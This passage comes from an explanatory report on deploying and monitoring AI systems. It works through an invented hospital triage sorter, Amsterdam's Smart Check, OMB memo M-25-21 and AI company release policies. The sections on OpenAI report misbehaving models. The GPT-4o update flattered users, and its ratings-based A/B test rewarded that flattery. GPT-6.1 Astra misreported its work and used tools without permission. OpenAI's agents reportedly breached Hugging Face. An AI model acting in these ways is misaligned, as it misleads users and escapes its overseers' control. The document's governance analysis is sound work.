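This is a serious drawback if the purpose of the audit is to learn what affected people think. If Spanish-speaking patients approve a report that a model drafted, the hospital learns little about the patients' own views. The assistant that suggests what to try seems safer, although six students said its ideas limited their own. The hospital could let patients start with their own messages and offer suggestions when they run out of ideas. It could also have them write down what went wrong before they see any automated verdict.

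Park and colleagues also showed the results to four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce and asked what they would need before acting on a finding. The evaluators wanted to know what the audit had covered and how it had produced each finding, and one asked who had taken part. They also wanted to be able to replay the same exchange after a fix, and to see evidence that the assistants were up to date and didn't keep suggesting similar things. One evaluator would start with the most severe failures, another with the most frequent, and a third with privacy and fairness problems, however rare.

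Four people from one industry can't represent everyone who receives such reports, but their requests are sensible and mostly easy to meet. With its members' permission, the patient group can give the hospital the exact wording of each message, when the patient sent it and when someone answered. The technical team can then run those messages through every later version of the sorter.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

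Amsterdam consulted affected people about a welfare AI system, tested it for bias and piloted it. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

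In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would eventually take over the caseworker's first screening. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to be right more often.

In the autumn of 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that members wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregularities, and that there was no transparency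 or democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the whole experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued with it.

To test the model for bias, officials first had to define fairness. They chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much depended on that choice. These are the figures for the city's first model:

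| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

An innocent non-Dutch applicant was much more likely than an innocent Dutch one to face an investigation. Yet the model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. Adjusting a model to close one of these gaps tends to widen another when the groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating.

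The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The team then retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight and others less. This removed most of the gap between nationalities but widened the gap between parents and other applicants. Before the pilot, the city stated in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

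In the 2023 pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also increased the number of investigations, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but there was no similarly simple fix for the reversed bias.

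The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Privacy law kept the individual records closed, so the journalists had to rely on totals the city calculated, and nobody outside the city has fully checked either account. According to both accounts, the city could not show that Smart Check didn't discriminate.

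The project team wanted about 12 more months. Hans de Zwart, who had been advising the city, recommended stopping, because the city had not shown that the algorithm was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

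Applicants then went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet told the reporters that the Participation Council had always said the old process discriminated. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center article. The alderman had good reason to stop Smart Check, but somebody also needed to be responsible for correcting the process that replaced it.

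### Objections to relying on user feedback

People who complain are not typical patients, so their complaints are a poor basis for estimating a miss rate. The patient group told the technical team where to look, and the labelled messages supplied the rate. People who never complain are a harder problem, because no correction works on a group that sends no reports. To reach them, the hospital could phone 50 patients chosen at random from those whose messages the sorter marked routine, and include some who write in languages that no complaint has mentioned.

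Users may also like things that harm them. Thumbs-up ratings helped make ChatGPT flatter its users in 2025, and a patient may be pleased with a quick reply that she has nothing to worry about. The hospital can reduce this problem by asking people what happened instead of whether they were satisfied. If a patient says she wrote on Monday and nobody phoned until Thursday, the team can check the log, and a nurse can judge whether the delay was dangerous. Asking what happened works less well when the system has affected the user's own judgement, as in the accounts of delusions. Dai and colleagues suggest that a reporting scheme can also accept reports from friends and family, who may see the harm first.

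The most serious objection is that consultation changes nothing if the people consulted have no power. Holstein told the National Academies workshop that frontline workers and community members who take part in AI projects rarely get a meaningful role in designing the measures. In Amsterdam, the alderman made his decision 20 months after the Participation Council called for a stop, and the reason he gave was the risk of discrimination. By the time the city council endorsed that decision, the Participation Council no longer existed. According to a notice from Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the city council had repealed the ordinance that the Participation Council was based on in January, because an evaluation found that the participation system wasn't working properly. The notice does not mention Smart Check. It promises a new participation system and says representative organisations will be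 consulted in the meantime.

Still, the Participation Council's advice did lead the city to remove variables that might have made the model worse. An organisation can also give such a body more power without letting it decide everything. At the invented hospital, the patient panel could have the right to receive a written answer from the medical director within two weeks and to question her in front of the board's safety committee. The hospital could also agree that after three similar reports, the technical team must report results separately for the group concerned, and nurses will read all of that group's messages until those results are in.

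It seems better to let the panel force a pause and an explanation than to give it a veto, and to leave the final decision to someone the safety committee can hold accountable. A veto would give the panel more power, but the panel would not have to answer to the patients left waiting if it blocked a sorter that would have helped. If the panel asks whether the hospital should use a sorter at all, the medical director has to answer that question. A lower miss rate for Spanish messages would not settle it, just as removing age from Smart Check did not settle whether Amsterdam should be scoring welfare applicants.

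## Deciding to release and accepting the risk that remains

When the four-week pilot ends, the medical director at the invented hospital has three options. She can have the nurses keep reading messages in order of arrival, release the sorter for every patient, or release it for everyone except patients who write in Spanish, whose messages would go straight to a nurse who reads Spanish. Whichever she chooses, some patients with urgent problems will wait too long. She has to estimate how many, decide whether the hospital can accept that, and sign the decision.

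### Working out the residual risk

She should start by looking at how the current queue performs, because a sorter that delays a few urgent patients may still be better. Suppose the data analyst timed four weeks of messages before the pilot and found that one urgent message in five, or 60 a week, waited longer than a day.

Judging by the 600-message test, the sorter would miss about six urgent messages in a typical week if the hospital released it to everyone. Three of those would be in Spanish, and the nurses who do the evening skim would miss them too. The nurses would catch some of the other three. The hospital had assumed they would catch four in five, but nobody had checked, so during the pilot the head of quality slipped 60 old urgent messages into the routine pile, all from patients the hospital had treated long before. The nurses found 40. At that rate they would miss about one of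 the three messages not in Spanish, so about four urgent messages a week would get past both the sorter and the nurses.

If Spanish messages go straight to a nurse, the sorter handles only the other 270 and misses about three. The evening skim then catches all but about one of those.

| Option | Urgent messages the sorter misses each week | Urgent messages that wait longer than a day |
|---|---|---|
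| Nurses read in order of arrival | None, because there is no sorter | About 60 |
| Release for all patients | About 6 of 300 | About 4 |
| Release, with Spanish messages sent to a nurse | About 3 of 270 | About 1 |

The third option also ends the argument over what "at most 3%" meant. Without the Spanish messages, the estimated miss rate is 1.1% and its upper limit is 2.4%, so the sorter meets the threshold whether it applies to the estimate or the upper limit. Leaving those messages out is fair because the sorter never handles them under this option. The nurse who reads them will occasionally overlook an urgent one. The hospital doesn't yet know how often, so it should record the nurse's miss rate as unknown rather than zero.

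"About one a week" is a rough figure. The sorter's long-run average could plausibly be from 1.4 to 6.5 misses a week, and the nurses' catch rate, measured at 40 out of 60, could plausibly be from 54% to 77%. The number of urgent messages that get through could therefore be as low as one about every three weeks or as high as three a week. Both rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the true figure is probably closer to one a week.

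The two safeguards may also fail on the same messages. The 60 messages in the pile were ordinary urgent ones, but those the sorter misses are probably vaguer than average. A tired nurse is likely to miss vague messages too. If the nurses catch only a third of the messages the sorter misses, two a week get through. The head of quality could check this by using only urgent messages that the sorter had marked routine, but the test produced just six of those in languages other than Spanish.

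One miss a week is about 50 a year. If the chief nurse estimates that one long delay in 50 does lasting harm, the sorter's misses would harm about one patient a year, while the present queue harms about 60 at the same rate. That comparison is the strongest argument for release. Each extra week of testing also leaves about 60 urgent patients waiting in the old queue, so the medical director should ask for two more weeks only if the result could change her decision.

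### The acceptance record

The medical director chooses the third option. Her decision needs a written record, short enough that the board's safety committee will read it:

| Entry | What the invented hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Use | Sorting patients' written messages into urgent and routine in all departments. Messages in Spanish go to a nurse unsorted. |
| Evidence | The current version missed 6 of 540 urgent messages (1.1%, interval 0.5% to 2.4%). Nurses skimming the routine pile caught 40 of 60 urgent messages. Pilot results and the reviewer's report attached. |
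| Dissent | A senior triage nurse expects the evening skim to get worse as people tire of it. The reviewer thinks two-thirds is optimistic for vague messages. The patient panel wants patients to know that software sorts their messages. |
| Residual risk | About one urgent message a week waits longer than a day, and possibly three. Two more wait some hours. Unknown: how many urgent messages the nurse reading Spanish overlooks. |
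| Who bears it | Patients who describe serious symptoms in vague or mild terms |
| Expiry | 31 August, six months after signature |
| Stop conditions | Four long delays in a week; any missed message about chest pain with breathlessness or suicidal intent; no evening skim two days running; nobody on duty who reads Spanish; any change to the model |
| Signature | The medical director's name and the date, with her answer to each objection |

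The dissent should be in the objectors' own words, since a summary by the project manager is likely to be milder. The medical director has to answer each objection, but she doesn't have to agree with it. She promises the triage nurse that the head of quality will repeat the check on the evening skim every month. She tells the reviewer that she would still release the sorter if two messages a week got through. At the panel's request, she adds a notice to the message page with a telephone number for anyone who can't wait.

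"Patients" is too vague an entry for "Who bears it", because the sorter changes which patients face long delays. In the old queue, they were whoever happened to write on a busy day. With the sorter, they are people who understate their symptoms. A fall from 60 delays to one is an enormous improvement, but some of those people would have had a quicker answer before, and a hospital that records only the total will not notice who they are.

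The expiry date means that the sorter stops on 31 August unless somebody shows that it should continue. Without that date, it would run until somebody gathered enough evidence to stop it. Six months is a compromise. If renewals were monthly, nobody would read them, and after three years the staff, the patients and probably the model would all have changed.

Some stop conditions are numerical limits, and the hospital has to allow for chance when it sets them. If long delays happen independently at an average of one a week, a week with four or more will occur by chance about once a year. If the average rises to three, about one week in three will have four or more, so a limit of four will probably catch the change within a month. A limit of two would stop the sorter by chance about one week in four, and the staff would soon learn to ignore it. Any such limit works only if the hospital looks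 for long delays, because it won't find out about them otherwise.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually candid account of a release decision that went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI had an update ready for GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to the company, the update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

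OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Results on its standard test sets, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other people's, and users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although the more specific worries were about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its written principles for model behaviour explicitly discourage it, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

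OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive reactions in the A/B test. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it published its account, in which it calls the launch "the wrong call".

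The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and then do well in a test that counts those ratings. The test was therefore likely to give a good result whether or not the update was an improvement. The testers' impression was vague, but it didn't depend on the ratings.

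OpenAI promised to change how it makes these decisions. It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception, reliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was impressions or indirect measurements and even when A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its test sets and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

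Somebody is uneasy about almost every release, and a company that waited until nobody was would release very little. It helps to ask whether the objection concerns something the tests measure. If a nurse at the invented hospital felt that the sorter was bad at recognising chest pain, but it had caught all of 80 urgent messages about chest pain, the medical director could reasonably go with the test. But if the nurse felt that patients were writing less since the pilot began, the test results wouldn't show whether she was right, and the director would have to look into it or accept it as an unmeasured risk. The objection to the GPT-4o update also concerned something the tests didn't measure. Finding out what the testers meant and writing a rough test for it might have taken a week or two, and the old version was working in the meantime.

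### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI made the opposite decision. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article from 28 September 2026, reports that the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had got worse in two respects. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

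Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy but more inclined to overstep its instructions. A single average score might have hidden this, so the decision depended on OpenAI treating alignment as a separate standard. The timing was awkward for OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* notes that the decision came just before a developer conference where the company has often presented new products.

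OpenAI may have learned from GPT-4o, but the 2026 decision was also easier. In 2025 the company had to weigh good test results against testers' unease, while in 2026 the alignment tests themselves gave bad results. The second case shows that OpenAI will act on a failed test at some commercial cost, but not what it would do if every test looked good and a few testers were uneasy. Releasing a model that overstepped its instructions would also have been embarrassing in 2026, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and in September Sam Altman had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the development of the most advanced models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases. In this case the wait was short, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the announcement.

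### How senior the signer should be

Neither account names the person who made the decision. In some fields the rules say how senior that person must be. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard on the safety of military systems, ties the answer to the size of the risk. Engineers first rate how bad an accident could be. "Catastrophic" includes any death, and "critical" includes permanent partial disability. They then rate how likely it is over the life of the system and read the risk level from a grid:

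| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the department's purchasing rules, a programme manager can accept medium and low risks. A serious risk goes to the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk to the head of acquisition for the whole service, such as the Navy. The right person has to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree. If later accidents show that a risk is greater than people thought, somebody has to accept it again at its new risk level.

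This arrangement takes the biggest decisions away from the people who most want the project to finish. A programme manager with a deadline has a reason to tolerate a dangerous fault. The head of acquisition, who oversees hundreds of other programmes, has less reason to, but she also knows less about the fault and has less time to learn. According to the standard, severity and likelihood are not enough to assess software, because nobody can use past data to estimate the chance that a software function will fail as they can for a mechanical part. The invented hospital can make a better estimate because it can test the sorter on hundreds of real messages, but that estimate holds only while the model and the messages stay much the same.

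On this grid, the sorter is a high risk. A missed blood clot can kill, and with 50 long delays a year, somebody will probably die because of one eventually. A hospital that copied the standard would leave the decision to the chief executive or the board instead of the medical director. However, the grid doesn't compare a new risk with the one it replaces. The old queue would also rate as high, and nobody at the hospital ever signed to accept that risk. A better rule would let the medical director accept a risk that is clearly lower than the present one. The decision would go to the board's safety committee if a release leaves some group worse off, or if the reviewer or the patient panel still objects after hearing her answer. The vague writers may well be worse off with the sorter, so the committee should see the record before it starts.

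### Memorandum M-25-21

The US government's civilian rules instead push risk acceptance down to lower-level officials. Memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), tells federal agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". It encourages agencies to choose officials who answer for the outcome of the work the AI is part of. The stated aim is swift action, but there is also a good safety argument for this approach, because an official who runs a benefits office will know what a wrong refusal does to a family. The memo does not define "appropriate" or provide a scale like the military one, so each agency decides how serious a risk has to be before a more senior official must accept it.

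The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Under the memo, AI for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is presumed to be high-impact, so a message sorter at a federal hospital would probably count. Before using such a system, the agency must test it and complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, likely effects, costs and plans for reassessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go into the file, and at the time of the decision the agency must show them to the person accepting the risk, who then signs.

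The memo requires that the signer be shown the comments, so she can't later say that nobody told her. But it doesn't require her to reply. An official could read that the test left out half the applicants, sign anyway and still comply in full. The invented hospital's record does require a reply, which takes perhaps an hour of the medical director's time.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive some of the requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting them would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. These limits are sensible, but the same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, a conflict of roles that IP Australia also accepted.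 Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, the people involved can opt out.

If a high-impact system does not meet the requirements and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply.

### What happened after the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. Some had complied. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards, and listed one high-impact system, which removes personal information from documents. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 high-impact systems, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage,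 which exempted them.

Other answers were less convincing. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its published inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and monitoring plans were still in progress. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact systems. Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor published an update.

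Agencies exempted several systems from the rules by relabelling them as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These changes may be correct, since office software is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But an agency that relabels a system just as the deadline arrives saves itself a lot of work, and an outsider reading the inventory can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding the rules. Waivers were very rare. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool even though it had classed the tool as not high-impact.

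Inventories show what agencies report about themselves, but an inspector general can check the files. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select work, and ExecutiveGov (2026) summarises the findings. Two of the systems had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance. Only one of the five had any record of data quality tests. Staff told the inspectors that they had checked the data for all five and found it fit for use, but the web page for the source database carries a warning against relying on its data instead of the original sources for operational decisions.

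M-25-21 makes the signature part of the impact assessment, so the two systems without an assessment presumably had no signed acceptance under the memo either. If one of them had been selecting the wrong taxpayers, nobody could have identified the official who had decided that this was tolerable. The IRS, which describes the systems as deployed, has since agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Its managers said that as of July they had received no guidance from the Treasury on carrying out the memo, but the IRS now has its own policy, which provides for independent review of every high-impact use.

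Five systems are a small sample from an inventory of 225, and FedScoop's article was written within weeks of the deadline, but both suggest that the rule about stopping is the weakest part of the memo. Agencies did retire some systems, but the IRS kept systems that were in daily use and lacked paperwork, and promised to supply it.

### Release rules at AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced models write their own rules for accepting risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can decide without the group, and company leaders appoint its members and chair. A committee of the board can review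 decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical", in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them even during development. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

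"Severe harm" here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework is dated 15 April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o rollout began, and a flattering chatbot fell well outside its scope. The company therefore had a clear rule about who accepts the risk of a catastrophe, but made the mistake of handling problems of behaviour through what was, by its own account, a less formal process.

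In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI already has a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that addresses legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act.

Anthropic's policy began with a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on published Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review, and has a separate part on what the whole industry should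 do. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic has since April let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. This makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer, but the power to request a review is much weaker than the power to stop a release.

Google DeepMind requires a group to approve model releases. Google DeepMind (2025) described a process in which staff write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level, and the model becomes generally available only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" approves it. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April, has a new section on governance.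 An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is favourable about the update overall but finds that section thin, and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

A forum is harder to pressure than one executive and can draw on more kinds of knowledge, but it brings back the problem of many hands. OpenAI's rule avoids this by naming the chief executive. The rule's weakness is that he also answers for the company's revenue and has a say in who advises him on safety.

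### The signer rarely bears the harm

People normally accept risks to themselves, as a patient does when she signs a consent form before an operation, but the medical director is accepting a risk to other people. If a patient with a blood clot waits three days because the sorter marked her message routine, the patient may die, while the director will at worst lose her job. The patient never agreed to that risk, so "imposing a risk" is arguably a more accurate term than "risk acceptance".

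Besides being unfair, this can distort the decision. In the earlier case, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and the right cut-off is 1%. Suppose a manager feels the full cost of false alarms, because her staffing budget pays for them, but only a tenth of the harm from misses. To her, a miss is about ten times as bad as a false alarm, so by the same formula she will prefer a cut-off of about 9%. She needn't be callous, because she sees the overtime bill every month, while most of the patients she harms will never know that a different cut-off would have helped them.

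One reply is that nobody else can sign. The hospital can't know in advance which patients the sorter will fail, and if it needed consent from every patient who might write, a single refusal would keep the others in a queue that delays 60 urgent messages a week. Whoever keeps the queue is also deciding for the patients. The reply is right that someone has to decide for others, but that doesn't justify letting her decide alone or on whatever terms she likes.

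Another is to make the signer bear more of the consequences, through her job, her pay or her reputation. This works against carelessness but can easily make her too cautious. After a release, newspapers can trace a death that follows a missed message to the person who signed, whereas the deaths that the old queue causes are spread out and nobody signed for them. A medical director who expects punishment only for the first kind will keep the queue, even if it harms 60 times as many people. The board's safety committee can correct for this by asking her to justify a refusal in the same detail as a release, with both figures in front of it.

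The people at risk could also have a say before she signs. The military standard requires something similar, the agreement of a users' representative, though a weapon can also hurt people who don't operate it. At the hospital, an unresolved objection from the patient panel would send the decision to the safety committee, where the panel could argue its case. This isn't consent either, because most of the panel's members are not the people who will be harmed. But the members have no staffing budget to protect, and they are more likely than a manager to ask what happens to patients who play down their symptoms.

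The hospital could return some of the choice to patients by adding a box to the message page that reads "I want a nurse to read this first". If 5% of patients ticked it, nurses would have 500 more messages to read promptly each week, which would take about 17 hours. That seems a reasonable amount of work to let people decline. The box would be least useful to patients who don't realize they need urgent care, because somebody who thinks her chest pain is indigestion has no reason to tick it.

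All these replies work better for a hospital than for a company that builds general models. The patients who bear the risk of the sorter come from the same group that benefits from shorter waits, and the hospital can ask them what they think. If a general model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims might never have used the model, and no box on a web page would protect them. The objection is strongest in cases like this, and internal signatures do little to answer it. The objection is a good argument for giving some authority to people outside the company, whether regulators or reviewers whom the company can't dismiss.

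### What a signature changes

A signature records who made the decision, when, and what that person had read. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch uses "we" throughout, so a reader can learn why the company launched the update but not whom to ask about it. If a patient at the invented hospital is harmed in July, the safety committee can start with the record. The medical director can't claim she never heard about the weakness of the evening skim, because she answered the nurse who raised it, and the nurse can prove she did so.

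The record also protects the signer. She accepted about one long delay a week, so a single delay in July doesn't show that she decided badly. The committee should ask whether the decision was reasonable given what she knew in March, and whether delays have stayed near the level she accepted. If there have been three a week since May, the March signature doesn't justify keeping the sorter running.

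Requiring a signature also gives somebody a chance to refuse, provided the form arrives before the sorter is live. That chance is of little use if the signer has no time to think. An official who spent an hour on each of the 90 high-impact systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs would need more than two working weeks, which is a good reason to share the signing among people who run the services concerned.

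The signature doesn't make the sorter miss fewer messages, correct a faulty test, or relieve anyone else of responsibility. The software company still has to disclose the faults it knows about, and a nurse who sees the sorter mark a stroke as routine still has to act, whatever the medical director accepted in March. People may neglect these duties because a risk feels like a senior person's responsibility once she has signed for it.

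A signed acceptance of risk doesn't bind the patients. M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a federal system can't use the memo to demand a remedy, even if no one signed the acceptance. The hospital's record is also an internal document. A patient who waited three days with a blood clot never accepted the risk, and the hospital owes her an explanation and possibly compensation, even if the medical director's decision was a good one.

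## Monitoring the system after release

The invented hospital's acceptance record says the sorter stops if four urgent messages in one week wait longer than a day, so somebody has to count those delays. Nurses eventually open every routine message to answer it, so the hospital can ask them to log any that should have been urgent and how long it waited. But by then the delay has happened, and a nurse who is booking an appointment isn't looking for signs of a blood clot. The hospital also needs other ways to find the sorter's mistakes and a plan for responding to them.

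### What a monitoring plan has to name

A monitoring plan names a signal to measure, its normal level (the baseline), the level that sets off an alarm, who reads the figure, the deadline for a response and who can act. For example, the sorter handles about 9,000 messages a week now that Spanish ones go straight to a nurse, and it flags about 900 as urgent, so the baseline is 10%. If it flags only 6% one Saturday, either the model has changed or patients are writing about different things. The data analyst or a deputy reads the figure every day. If it is below 7% or above 13%, they phone the chief nurse, who can switch the sorter off.

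The deadline should depend on how much harm a delay would do. If the sorter's misses rose from three a week to nine, the evening skim would still catch about two-thirds of them, so two more patients a week would wait longer than a day. If the hospital discussed its figures only at a monthly meeting, about nine more patients could wait too long before anyone raised the problem.

### How much a sample of 200 can show

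An obvious signal is the number of urgent messages a nurse finds when she carefully re-reads some of the routine ones. Suppose she re-reads 200 each week, picked at random from the 8,100 or so that the sorter marks routine, before the evening skim. This takes just under seven hours. If m of the 8,100 are missed urgent messages, the chance that her sample contains at least one is about

1 − (1 − 200/8,100)^m.

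With the usual three misses, she has about a 7% chance of finding at least one in a given week. With nine, the chance is about 20%, so she would find nothing in four weeks out of five even though the sorter had become three times as dangerous. She would need 14 weeks at that level to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

To have a 95% chance of finding a miss within a single week, the hospital would have to re-read about 2,300 messages, which would take 77 hours, or two nurses working full-time. Finding one still wouldn't prove that anything had changed, because a sample that large would contain at least one miss in 63% of ordinary weeks. The hospital would have to compare the number of misses with the number it expects.

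The nurse is more likely to find a miss in the same seven hours if she reads mostly messages just below the sorter's cut-off for flagging, where many of its misses probably fall. Suppose six of nine misses are among the 800 routine messages closest to the cut-off. If she reads 150 of those and 50 of the other 7,300, her chance of finding at least one miss rises from 20% to about 72%. The analyst then has to weight the results, counting each miss among the 150 as about five in the whole pile and each miss among the 50 as 146. A miss among the 50 would be alarming because it would suggest that the sorter is often wrong about messages it classifies with high confidence.

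### Signals that cover more of the messages

The nurses who do the evening skim already look at every routine message, and they should find about two of the sorter's three misses each week. If they log each one, the hospital gets a weekly count with no extra reading. If the misses tripled, the nurses would find about six a week. An alarm that goes off at six or more in a week would do so by chance about once a year, and would catch the tripling within two weeks about 80% of the time. But tired nurses find fewer urgent messages, which makes the sorter look better. The head of quality's monthly check on the skim helps show whether a falling count means that the sorter is missing fewer messages or that the nurses are finding fewer of its misses.

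The technical team can also replay a fixed test set through the live sorter every night. The sorter missed 6 of the 540 urgent test messages that weren't in Spanish. If an update raised that to 18, at least 12 messages would change from urgent to routine, and the team could read them the next morning. The team should first replay the test several times on an unchanged version to learn how much the answers normally vary between runs.

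A replay can detect changes in the model but not in the patients. Suppose the hospital opens a maternity clinic in May, and women start sending messages saying they have a headache and a puffy face and hands. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. If the test set has no messages from pregnant women, the replay will still show 6 misses in 540, no matter how many of the new messages the sorter gets wrong.

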